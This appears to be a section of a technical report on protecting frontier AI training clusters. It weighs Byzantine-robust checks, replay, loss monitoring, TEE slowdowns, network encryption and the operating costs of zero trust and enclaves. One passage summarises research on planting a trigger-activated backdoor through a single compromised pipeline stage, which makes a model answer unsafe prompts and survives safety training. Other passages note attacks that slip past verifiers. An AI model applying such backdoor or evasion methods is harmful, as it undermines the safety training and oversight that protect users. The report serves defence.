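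Experiments on language models are still far from frontier scale. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests its defence on models with about 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, on a single-GPU workstation. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies how hidden malicious behaviour spreads from one attacker among 16 nodes, and finds that honest nodes absorb some of it and pass it on. Its defence has nodes share the results of their checks, and works as long as most nodes are honest. A flaw in a software image that every node runs could compromise most of them at once, and the defence would no longer have the honest majority it needs.

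### Checks between pipeline stages

In a pipeline, each stage does a different part of the calculation, so robust rules for averaging gradients cannot be applied across the stages' outputs. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the activations and gradients passing through it, and flags a worker whose output differs too much from that average. Workers with repeated violations are removed from the run.

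In a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, the verifiers caught most attacks on the activations, often within seven steps. But they completely missed four attacks on the gradients passing backwards, all of which reversed signs. Those attacks raised the final loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, by 0.07 to 0.17 compared with a clean run. In a larger test, with about 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, the system found 69 per cent of the malicious workers, and the loss was about 0.05 above normal.

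Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect can do only limited damage to training. They prove a version of this under simplified conditions, including an honest majority in every stage. The system also needs trusted verifiers, honest first and last stages, and an initial period with only honest workers. A company could meet those conditions more easily than a network of volunteers could, but an intruder might also compromise a trusted verifier.

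### Repeating and replaying the work

A more direct check is to repeat a node's calculation on another machine. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that duplicating every calculation would use half of all computing resources, and Blanchard and colleagues reject similar schemes because they defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

An operator could check a sample instead. Suppose a cluster has 250 groups of 64 accelerators, and an extra group repeats the work of a randomly chosen group at every step. That would add 0.4 per cent to the total computation. If a malicious group interfered at every step, the operator would catch it after 250 steps on average. If it interfered only ten times, the chance of catching it would be about 4 per cent.

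Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks can damage training within a few steps. This is less of a problem for a company that keeps checkpoints, since it can go back to one from before the attack. But it has to discover the attack first, and it loses the training done since that checkpoint.

The operator could also record the inputs and replay part of the run later. Reproducing the results exactly is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the answer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A replay therefore has to use the same order of operations and, in practice, much the same software and hardware. Replacing a failed node with a spare or regrouping the accelerators can change the order, so the operator has to record those changes as well.

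If a replay doesn't have to match the original results exactly, an attacker can hide a small change within the allowed difference. An exact replay would detect even a tiny change, but only if the operator knows what the node originally sent. A ring all-reduce doesn't keep each node's contribution separately, so nodes would have to log hashes of what they received and sent, and an auditor would need the same inputs to repeat the addition. The replay machine also has to be free of whatever flaw the attacker used on the original node.

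### Watching the loss

Operators already watch the training loss, so they should notice a crude attack. In Dolatabadi's experiments without verification, workers that sent only zeros as activations raised the final loss from 3.8 to 11.8. Kimi K2's loss curve had no spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, so a jump like that would have stood out.

Smaller changes are harder to recognise. The sign reversals that Dolatabadi's verifiers missed raised the loss by less than 0.2, which the researchers could measure only because they had a clean run for comparison. A company training a frontier model usually has no second run of the same size, so it has to compare the loss with a forecast from smaller models.

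An attacker may also be able to change the model's behaviour with little effect on the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), an attacker controlled one middle stage out of four during fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion parameters. The attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The validation loss, measured on data kept out of training, hardly changed. With the trigger present, the model answered 94 per cent of unsafe prompts, and it still answered more than 60 per cent after further safety training.

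The model was small, and the experiment covered fine-tuning rather than a complete pretraining run. The attacker needed a copy of the starting model and had to know which layers the stage contained. An intruder inside a company's cluster could plausibly find both.

The same attack would be easier to detect if several nodes held copies of the compromised stage. Those copies should have identical weights after each update, so comparing their hashes would reveal a node that had changed only its own. This would not help if the node could spread its changes to the other copies through the optimiser, or if there were no other copies, as when full sharding splits a single copy of the model across the cluster.

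### Where identity checks help

Identity checks can keep a compromised node from reaching things its part of the training doesn't need. Storage is the clearest case. A node in a 16-stage pipeline needs about 125 gigabytes of a checkpoint to restart, but a credential that opens the whole checkpoint would give an intruder all 2 terabytes. Giving each node access only to its own stage would keep about 94 per cent of the weights out of reach. Under full sharding, the same restriction would do little to protect the current model, because each node receives all of it during training. It could still protect older models, training data and the company's code.

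Confinement can also stop the intruder from entering other jobs or sending commands to the management plane. That may matter more than anything the node can do within its own job, because an intruder who controls the management plane could control every node.

These checks don't reduce what a node receives as a legitimate participant. A node that passed its admission check and has valid keys still gathers the weights under full sharding, and it can still submit false gradients or miscalculate partial sums. A TEE could keep the gathered weights from an intruder who controls only the host.

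Robust aggregation relies on counting workers, so each worker needs an identity that the others can't copy. If 250 workers each contribute one gradient, an attacker with one node controls one contribution. But if that node can impersonate 125 others, the attacker controls a majority, and robust aggregation loses its guarantee. A key shared by a whole group, as in Ultra Ethernet, may not prevent this impersonation.

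## What per-node protection costs in training speed

A TEE that hides the weights from a node's own operating system slows training. Published estimates of the slowdown range from a few per cent to more than fortyfold, mainly because researchers measured different things. Many of the lowest figures come from trained models answering questions, and the highest come from a group that had to imitate the protection in software.

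The slowdown also depends heavily on the level of protection. Admission and confinement add very little time to a run. Encrypting traffic may barely slow training or slow it a lot, depending on which hardware does it. Protecting the workload from an untrusted host usually slows training the most.

### Admission and confinement

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that programs can run on an accelerator in confidential mode only after attestation succeeds. If attestation takes five minutes, which is an assumption, and every node goes through it at once, it adds about 0.004 per cent to the length of a 90-day run.

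Checking replacement nodes could add more delay, because the rest of the job may have to wait for them. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a 90-day run would be interrupted about 700 times. If each interruption required a new node that took five minutes to check, the delays would total 58 hours, or 2.7 per cent of the run. An operator can avoid nearly all of this delay by checking spare nodes in advance.

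Confinement should slow training even less, since comparing a packet's partition key with a list is simple for a switch. In Amazon's cloud, separate cards process the network packets, according to AWS's *Nitro system considerations for performance tuning*, so enforcing a customer's network rules on those cards need not take time from the host processor. Speed is therefore a weak argument against either of these grades.

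### What slows a protected node

Because an accelerator in confidential mode can't read the host's protected memory directly, the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that transfer speed on the fastest route from host to accelerator fell from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11.

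Adding processor threads doesn't speed up data transfer to an accelerator. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one thread could send an accelerator about 10 gigabytes a second, while sixteen threads sent only about half that. The current software uses a single processor core to encrypt the traffic for each accelerator.

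Within one server, per-node protection slows training fairly little, because most of the data stays on the accelerators. If each accelerator had to save 100 gigabytes in a checkpoint, copying it to the host would take ten seconds with protection instead of about two. With one checkpoint an hour, the extra eight seconds would lengthen the run by about 0.2 per cent.

Commands also have to cross the protected link. The host processor sends the accelerator a command to start each small program, or kernel, and a training step can involve thousands of them. Khan and colleagues found that issuing a command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. With eight accelerators, it took about 31 microseconds.

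Engineers can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of kernels and replaying it with one command. In an artificial test that imitated text generation, with 181 kernels per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with it.

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200 and B300, also encrypt the data they send one another over NVLink. Verma and Drean found that large transfers kept 89 per cent of their normal bandwidth, but that each exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds regardless of size. Encryption therefore slows many small exchanges more than a few large ones.

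The remaining problem is that confidential mode makes the program wait for some copies that would normally run in the background while it does arithmetic. Khan and colleagues found that this cut throughput by 34 to 39 per cent when a small model was generating text on one accelerator. Moving the copy to a separate thread restored the normal speed, so the slowdown was largely a software problem.

A rough example shows why overlap matters so much. Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, with eight spent on arithmetic and two spent waiting for exchanges. Another three seconds of exchanges happen during the arithmetic and add no time to the step.

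- If the links lose 11 per cent of their bandwidth, the two seconds of waiting become about 2.25.
- If 20,000 exchanges each take an extra 12 microseconds, that adds 0.24 seconds.
- If the system can no longer hide the other exchanges, they add about 3.4 seconds.

The slower links and the fixed delays together make the step about 5 per cent longer. Losing the overlap as well makes it about 39 per cent longer.

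### Three measurements of training

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied data-parallel training with GPU TEEs. NVIDIA had not publicly released the drivers needed to use several accelerators in one protected virtual machine, so the team wrote its own programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients on the GPUs.

With per-node protection, a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average across six models. For GPT-2-XL, an old language model that is tiny by current standards, it took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the figure for GPT-2-XL rose to 81.8 times.

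The ring all-reduce accounts for much of this growth, because every hop around the ring needs fresh encryption. If a step includes k all-reduces among n GPUs, Lee and colleagues count the cryptographic operations as

4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL used 142 all-reduces per step, which required 1,704 operations on four GPUs. ResNet-50, a small image model, used five, which required 60. GPT-2-XL also had little arithmetic to run during the delays, because each GPU had room for only one training example at a time.

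Software normally splits gradients into many small batches so that it can send some while calculating others. Lee and colleagues tried fewer, larger batches. In their two-GPU test, this cut the number of transfers from 145 to nine, while the security overhead of each transfer rose by only 60 per cent. The total security overhead fell by about 90 per cent. With the same setting on four GPUs, training GPT-2-XL still took 3.03 times as long as it did without protection.

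Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models for customers inside TEEs. They used NVIDIA's real confidential mode on two servers, one with eight H200 accelerators and one with eight B300s. Confidential mode reduced training throughput by 18 to 32 per cent.

The lower figures come from full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights of an existing model. Training speed fell by 18 per cent for a 31-billion-parameter model on the H200s and 21 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter model on the B300s. The higher figures, 30 and 32 per cent, come from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA involves less arithmetic per step but much of the same coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Full fine-tuning is the better guide to a frontier training run, which also updates all the weights.

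Khan and colleagues trained two models on one machine with eight B200s, with confidential mode on and off. Turning it on raised the time per step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds (13 per cent) for a 41-billion-parameter model, and from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds (11 per cent) for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters.

They also trained the first model with 8-bit numbers, which take up less space than the usual 16-bit ones. With protection, each step took 18.0 seconds instead of 14.5, or 24 per cent longer. Their headline range of 10 to 13 per cent for training excludes this result. They recommend using 16-bit numbers in confidential mode, and on their machine the 8-bit version was slightly slower than the 16-bit one even without protection.

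### Why the results differ

The very large slowdowns come from software that imitated the protection. Verma and Drean point out that the California study used emulated drivers. Lee and colleagues compared their programs with a real H100 in confidential mode, and for language models the running times differed by only 1.3 per cent on average. But they used a single GPU, so the comparison couldn't test gradient exchange, which caused most of the slowdown.

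Lee and colleagues also encrypted NVLink traffic, which NVIDIA leaves unencrypted on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that this is true even in the confidential mode for eight GPUs. Lee and colleagues knew this and chose a stricter standard, in which an attacker might be able to read the links. That standard is reasonable to study, but the result mostly shows how slow encryption is when it runs as an ordinary program on the GPU. Blackwell has since added encryption to these links with far less slowdown.

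Even in the California study, the slowdown depended heavily on the training method. With full sharding across two GPUs, a step took only 21 per cent longer. Companies combine several methods to train large models, so the forty-one-fold figure for plain data parallelism is a poor basis for rejecting TEEs.

The results of the other two studies are closer when both are expressed as lost throughput. Khan and colleagues report how much longer a step takes, while Verma and Drean report how much throughput falls. A step that takes 13 per cent longer means 12 per cent less throughput, and one that takes 24 per cent longer means 19 per cent less. Across the two studies, throughput falls by 10 to 21 per cent for training that updates all the weights.

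Different models and software could account for much of the remaining gap. Small differences may also be noise, since Verma and Drean ran each training test only once in each mode. Khan and colleagues report that one of their early tests showed a 16 per cent loss instead of the true 2 per cent, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state and nobody had restarted the machine.

Researchers disagree about what slows training. Khan and colleagues attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted exchanges between accelerators. But Verma and Drean found an 18 per cent loss on H200s, which don't encrypt those exchanges. They also measured nearly the same fixed delay per exchange on both accelerator generations, and concluded that most of it came from NVIDIA's firmware preparing the exchange.

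The B200 results also suggest that reduced bandwidth explains only part of the slowdown. Khan and colleagues measured NVLink bandwidth losses of up to about 18 per cent. With a loss that large, even a step made up entirely of large transfers would take only 22 per cent longer, yet the 8-bit run took 24 per cent longer. Fixed delays probably contributed, and better firmware might reduce them.

The advertised slowdowns of 1 to 3 per cent are for finished models generating text. Khan and colleagues achieved these figures with carefully adapted software, but Verma and Drean found that without those changes the time per token could more than double. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then learns from them, so a company planning such a run would need to know how much of the run's time goes to each.

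### The effect on a 90-day run

If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, a run that would have taken T days takes

T / (1 − L)

With a 21 per cent loss of training speed, a 90-day run takes 90 / 0.79, or about 114 days. This is longer than the 109 days given by adding 21 per cent to 90, because the cluster also works more slowly during the extra days.

In the table, the B200 results come from Khan and colleagues, the H200 and B300 results from Verma and Drean, and the emulated result from Lee and colleagues.

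| Accelerators | Training | Throughput lost | A 90-day run becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 10% | 100 days |
| 8 B200 | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 12% | 102 days |
| 8 H200 | 31 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 18% | 110 days |
| 8 B200 | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 19% | 112 days |
| 8 B300 | 70 billion parameters, full fine-tuning | 21% | 114 days |
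| 4 GPUs, emulated | GPT-2-XL after tuning | 67% | 273 days |

A company that seriously fears losing its model might accept a delay of ten days, but 24 days is harder to accept when competitors release new models every few months. The company could instead use more accelerators. To finish in 90 days despite a 21 per cent loss of speed, it would need about 27 per cent more, assuming that speed rises in proportion to their number.

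These figures apply the results from one server to a whole cluster, which is a big assumption.

### From one server to thousands

None of the three studies measured training across more than one server. Their accelerators exchanged data over short links inside a machine. A frontier run also sends gradients over the network fabric between servers, where confidential mode may slow training the most.

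Khan and colleagues report that the B200's confidential mode stops network cards from using RDMA to read an accelerator's memory directly. Data must instead go from the sending accelerator to its host, then to the receiving host, and then to the receiving accelerator, passing through the slow bounce buffers at both ends.

They did not measure the effect, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In the trillion-parameter example used earlier, each accelerator sends about 62 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes 1.25 seconds through a 400-gigabit port. At the 10 gigabytes a second they measured through a bounce buffer, sending the same data would take more than six seconds. Some of that time might overlap with arithmetic, but if it was already difficult to overlap 1.25 seconds of communication, the longer transfer would slow training much more.

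Lee and colleagues also expect encryption by the host processor to become the main bottleneck once training spreads beyond one node. If they are right, the figures of 10 to 21 per cent underestimate the losses in a large cluster of this kind.

Newer hardware could remove the detour. TDISP, the standard for connecting devices securely to a TEE, could let the accelerator and the network card exchange data directly inside the protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Blackwell can use TDISP with a compatible processor and the right firmware and drivers. Khan and colleagues expect TDISP to restore direct transfers, but the B200 system they tested did not yet support it, and the network card has to support it too.

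Larger protected machines also reduce the traffic that must cross the fabric. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, advertises "near-unencrypted performance" across the 72 accelerators of a Vera Rubin rack. If that holds for training, it would be a big improvement on an eight-accelerator server. A run on 16,000 accelerators would still need more than 200 such racks, and the gradients would have to travel between them.

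Uneven slowdowns would also matter more in a large cluster. If confidential mode slows most nodes by 15 per cent and a few by 40, training may run only as fast as those few. A test on one healthy server can't show how often this would happen.

Finding the slow nodes could also be harder. Confidential mode turns off the hardware performance counters that engineers use to study code on the accelerator, because an attacker could use them to infer what the code is doing. Khan and colleagues also warn that the usual timing functions give unreliable results. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. Engineers could tune their software in that mode before a run, but using it during the run would weaken the protection.

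The slowdown also depends on how engineers divide the model. Khan and colleagues expect encrypted links to slow tensor parallelism the most and pipeline parallelism very little. A pipeline also limits each node's access to the weights, so a company worried about compromised nodes has two reasons to accept some idle time in the pipeline.

### Encryption in the network card

A company can encrypt traffic on the fabric without using TEEs. The network card reads the accelerator's memory as usual and encrypts the data on its way out, so the data doesn't need to pass through a bounce buffer.

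Encryption adds little data. Ultra Ethernet's 16-byte tag, for example, adds about 0.4 per cent to a 4,096-byte packet. The effect on training speed depends mainly on whether the network card can encrypt data as fast as it can send it.

AWS's *Data protection*, part of its guidance for high-performance computing, states that traffic between cluster members over its fast network interface is encrypted automatically "with no impact to performance". On some types of server, Amazon's Nitro hardware encrypts this traffic with 256-bit keys. This is encouraging because customers train models on such clusters, but the guidance includes no benchmark to support the performance claim.

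Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) wrote in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that software encryption had used about 0.7 per cent of the processing power across Google's data centres. Moving the work to network cards, with a protocol called PSP, saved 0.5 per cent. These figures cover all kinds of services, most of which communicate much less intensively than training nodes do. They show that hardware encryption works on a very large scale, but they don't measure its effect on the length of a training step.

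Google developed PSP partly because cards that used IPsec had to store too many keys. Storing 256 bytes for each direction of ten million connections would take 5 gigabytes. Training needs far fewer connections. In a cluster of 16,000 cards, a card with one connection to every other card would need about 8 megabytes. That may still be a lot for the fast memory on a network card, but a card connected to only 256 others would need 131 kilobytes.

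*Falcon* (Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2025) describes newer Google network hardware that can encrypt traffic with either PSP or IPsec as it passes through. The hardware supports RDMA at 200 gigabits a second, half the speed of the ports in Lablup's cluster.

Other evidence suggests that operators should test their network cards before relying on them. *RoCE BALBOA* reports that a server encrypting RDMA traffic on 16 processor cores could fill only a small fraction of a 100-gigabit link, while encryption hardware in the paper's own card did much better. It also reports that the built-in encryption hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards couldn't keep up with full network speed. The paper promotes an alternative to those cards, but an operator could check the claim in an afternoon with two servers.

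Hardware encryption could plausibly slow a training run only slightly, but no one has published a comparison of the same large run with encryption on and off.

### Adding gradients in the switch

Encryption can also prevent switches from adding up the gradients, a shortcut that some clusters rely on. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) cites research showing that this shortcut can cut traffic by up to half and delays by a factor of 3 to 18. With this shortcut, each accelerator in the trillion-parameter example would send 31 gigabytes instead of 62, taking about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.25.

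End-to-end encryption normally prevents network switches from adding numbers, because they can't read them. According to Verma and Drean, Blackwell's confidential mode treats the NVLink switches as untrusted and turns off addition inside them. Hopper's confidential mode trusts the switches. Verma and Drean expect other delays on Blackwell to shrink as the software improves, but they regard the delay from losing addition in the switches as a consequence of the design.

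*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), which presents an early system for adding gradients in switches, suggests that operators might leave training traffic unencrypted. That may have been sensible for ordinary research clusters, but it is riskier for a company that expects attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

An operator willing to trust the switches could use MACsec, which decrypts the data at each switch. The switch could then, in principle, add the gradients and encrypt the total before sending it on.

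Chrapek and colleagues propose a way for a switch to add numbers it cannot read. Each node adds a secret number to its value before sending it, and the nodes later subtract the sum of the secrets from the total. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock.

Suppose the limit is 100 and three nodes have the values 3, 5 and 4. They add their secret numbers, 70, 20 and 45, and send 73, 25 and 49. The switch adds these to get 147, which wraps around to 47. The secrets add up to 135, which wraps around to 35. Subtracting 35 from 47 gives 12, the correct total, and the switch has received none of the original values. The nodes use new secrets each time.

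The system reached about 80 per cent of the network's normal throughput. If that held for the trillion-parameter example, the exchange would take about 0.8 seconds, still faster than an ordinary ring. But gradients are usually fractions stored with limited precision, and the designers had to trade accuracy against security and message size to handle them. The method is mainly meant to keep the values secret, so a hostile switch could still add the wrong numbers, and the nodes would need a separate check to detect this.

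## What each design costs to run

Both designs use staff time as well as cluster time. Per-node verification requires staff to maintain keys and lists of approved firmware, and it can stop a training run by rejecting a healthy machine. An enclave requires fewer machine checks but slows engineers down, because code, data and visitors have to pass through its boundary.

### Keys and certificates

Suppose a cluster has 2,000 nodes, and each contains eleven devices with their own certificates: the host, its management controller, a DPU and eight network cards. That makes 22,000 certificates. If each lasts 90 days, a certificate needs renewing about every six minutes. Software can handle the renewals, but if one in a thousand fails, someone will have to fix one by hand about every four days.

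Certificates issued on the same day also expire on the same day. An operator who sets up the whole cluster in a week should stagger the renewals, or a short outage of the certificate service could lock out thousands of nodes at once. The service also has to be working whenever a spare node joins a run.

Network cards can renew many of the keys for encrypted traffic automatically, but setting up the system that manages those keys is harder. In slides for a November 2025 supercomputing conference, the security company ShorePoint listed ways to integrate key management as work still to be done. It also asked vendors for workable FIPS modes, which restrict a product to government-approved cryptography.

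### Approved firmware

The work of approving firmware depends on how many server models the cluster has. If there are four models, each with six checked components, and each component is updated four times a year, staff would have to approve 96 updates annually, whether the cluster had 500 nodes or 10,000.

While a firmware update is spreading through the cluster, both the old and new versions have to pass the check. Staff should remove the old version from the approved list afterwards. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall firmware with a known flaw and still pass.

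Some updates are urgent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, where a firmware bug made storage drives read-only and caused a growing number of failures. An operator in that position will want to install a fix quickly, and a slow approval process wastes training time.

Maintenance may also be hard to schedule. Over 73 days, 60-node training sessions occupied Lablup's cluster about 96.6 per cent of the time, leaving roughly two and a half days for everything else.

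### Repaired nodes

A repaired node may come back with a new network card or mainboard, so staff have to record the new identifiers, check the firmware and issue new certificates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required a repair by the vendor. If the same share of 2,000 nodes failed, 40 to 100 would return each month. If each node needed half an hour of extra security work, the total would be 20 to 50 hours a month, much less than one full-time job.

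Much of this work may come from the same few machines. In Lablup's 63-node cluster, three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs.

A forgotten step can cost far more than the labour. After technicians replaced hardware in Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired nodes couldn't rejoin. The training job needed 60 nodes and the cluster had only three spares, so attempts to restart it failed for hours. An expired certificate or a missing firmware measurement could stop a run in the same way. Lablup solved its problem by switching to floating licences, which aren't tied to particular machines, but that solution isn't available for security certificates because they have to be.

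### How one rejected node stops a run

In ordinary synchronous training, the software gives each communication group a fixed list of members. If one node disappears, the others have to stop, bring in a replacement, rebuild their connections and reload the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues found that rebuilding the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The delay is the same when a security check ejects a healthy node by mistake.

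Training already stops often, even without security checks. Meta's Llama 3 run, described in 2024, averaged almost eight unexpected interruptions a day. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware failures caused 78 per cent of them, but automated recovery kept the run training more than 90 per cent of the time. Meta's newer job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine a day on a cluster twice the size of Llama 3's. The job spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time training.

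Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to ten minutes, so the cluster would train only 44 per cent of the time. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of this size would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute estimate must reflect less reliable machines or additional kinds of failure.

Large clusters also magnify rare mistakes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training, cites an estimate that if each link from a network card to a switch failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure in less than half an hour. The same arithmetic applies to security checks. If a check wrongly rejects any given node once every M hours on average, a cluster of n nodes will have a false rejection every

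M / n hours

If each node were falsely rejected once every ten years, a 2,000-node cluster would lose a healthy node every 44 hours, or about 49 times in a 90-day run. A 12,500-node cluster would lose one every seven hours. Lablup's cluster lost 0.98 hours per failure on average. If each false rejection lost the same amount of time, the 49 rejections would take up about 48 hours, or 2.2 per cent of the run.

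Looser checks would wrongly reject fewer nodes but miss more compromised ones. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in detecting ordinary failures, since a worker that is only out of sync with the others can look broken.

An operator can lose less training progress by saving a checkpoint before removing a suspect node. Saving one took Lablup's cluster about 18 to 32 seconds. But saving first leaves a possible attacker connected for longer, and the checkpoint may include the attacker's changes.

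Meta proposes restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the missing node while the other groups continue training. In recovery tests on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that this cut the delay from ten minutes to three, which would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent. Strict checks on nodes would then lead to much less lost training time. However, the returning GPUs fetch the weights directly from other GPUs within tens of seconds, so the operator has to check every replacement before that transfer begins.

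### Faults that look like attacks

Security staff may also have to investigate ordinary hardware faults. Of the interruptions to Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 involved invalid numbers or silent data corruption, in which a machine produces wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

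Someone who assumes breach would have to ask whether an attacker caused that jump. Boot measurements would probably not settle the question, since a faulty chip can run approved firmware. Meta built a tool that runs the same training calculation on different servers and compares the results. It can find defective machines, but a compromised server could behave correctly during the test.

### Sessions and logs on supercomputers

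In NIST's 2025 draft overlay, Guo and colleagues make several exceptions for long jobs. They advise operators not to terminate sessions automatically on compute nodes while a job is running. A user may seem inactive only because one node is waiting for another, and ending the session could leave the job hanging. They also warn that re-authentication can disrupt jobs, and note that operators often set its interval to infinity. They still expect administrators to re-authenticate as normal in the management zone.

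These exceptions are mainly about idle users. They would not be a good reason to keep a node in a job after it fails a security check.

The draft also gives compute nodes the lowest priority for detailed logging, after the management zone, the access zone and storage, in that order. Parallel jobs can record the same event many times, and the volume of logs can slow the system down. If 2,000 nodes each wrote 100 entries a second, at 200 bytes per entry, they would produce about 3.5 terabytes a day.

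A frontier company could afford to store that much, since a single checkpoint on Lablup's much smaller cluster took up about 1.3 terabytes. Searching the logs for signs of an intruder would be harder than storing them. But if the company records very little on its compute nodes, it may never learn what an intruder did there. Guo and colleagues urge particular caution about reducing logs of privileged actions, and the company would do well to keep those even if it discards most others.

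### What supercomputer experts expect

Tyson Macaulay and Daksha Bhasker interviewed supercomputer owners and other experts for a 2024 article, *High Performance Computing Infrastructure and Zero Trust Architecture*. They organised their findings around the four levels of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes the lowest level, "traditional", as having separate controls, fixed configurations and limited visibility. "Initial" adds some automation, "advanced" adds central monitoring and enforcement, and "optimal" is fully automated and grants access only when someone needs it.

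Haddock (2025), in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*, summarises the difficulties they found in each of the model's five areas, or pillars:

| Pillar | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|
| Identity | The optimal level would probably be too expensive and complex, and would make the machines harder to use |
| Devices | Automated checks could raise false alarms and interrupt jobs |
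| Networks | Encrypting traffic between all processes would require costly key management and skilled staff |
| Applications and workloads | Continuous assessment would slow programs and use more memory |
| Data | Advanced protection, such as TEEs, would probably add long delays |

These are expectations from interviews, and Haddock doesn't say how many people took part. Researchers have since measured some of the delays from TEEs, which are smaller on a single server than this summary suggests. The concerns about false alarms and key management have held up better, and they would also apply to a training cluster.

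Most of the objections concern the upper levels of CISA's model. An operator who accepts all the objections could still check firmware when a node joins, or use switches to keep jobs apart. The identity problem may also be easier for an AI company, which has far fewer users to manage.

The question was still open in late 2025, when Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee called fitting zero trust into traditional supercomputing a "critical challenge" in the conference session *Zero Trust in HPC Centers*.

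### Working inside an enclave

In a strict enclave, staff must review, sign and import all code before it can run. This is manageable for planned releases but delays fixes when a run is stuck. The engineers who trained Solar Open on Lablup's cluster faced software that didn't yet support their accelerators and a data-loading problem that made one start-up take more than eight hours. If a fix took five attempts and each needed an hour of review and signing, the cluster would be idle for five more hours.

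Moving text data into the enclave is fairly easy. At four bytes per token, the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Kimi K2 would come to about 62 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could deliver in 14 hours. Images and video would take longer. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model may need websites or software tools, which staff would have to copy in and keep up to date.

Getting diagnostic data out of an enclave is much harder. Meta's tool for finding faulty servers keeps up to about 1 megabyte of records per GPU. A full set from 16,000 GPUs could reach 16 gigabytes, which would take about a day and a half to send out at a limit of 1 megabit per second. When the tool runs beside the cluster, it completes an analysis in less than five seconds. Engineers therefore need to keep such tools inside the enclave and go in to use them.

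The operator may also have to let in people from other companies. Five organisations, including the suppliers of the accelerators and the storage, shared the monitoring data from Lablup's cluster. Together they diagnosed a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four. An enclave operator would have to vet the suppliers' engineers or choose records to send them, and choosing the right records is hard before anyone knows what is wrong.

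If engineers can't log in from home, the company also needs people on site at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people once holidays are included. When staff restarted Lablup's training by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53 hours. The long delays came from failures at night and at weekends.

Haddock says the isolated enclaves that US agencies have built for sensitive supercomputing are "very expensive" and make it harder to share information. Sharing matters less to a company that wants to keep its model secret, but its own researchers still need to see results.

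### Training across sites

An enclave is simplest when it fits in one building, but the largest clusters span several buildings and have to send gradients between them. With a trillion-parameter model and a 20-second training step, two sites would each have to send about 2 terabytes per step. That requires at least 800 gigabits a second in each direction, which is 800,000 times an egress limit of 1 megabit a second.

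The company therefore has to either include the link in the enclave and protect its whole length, or limit each run to the machines it can fit at one site. If everything is at one site, a fire or a long power failure could stop all training. Guo and colleagues note that a fully working second supercomputer is often too expensive to keep as a backup.

### Replacing cryptography

Companies may soon have to change much of the cryptography in their clusters. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so an operator can't tell from the statement which devices are affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum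 standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

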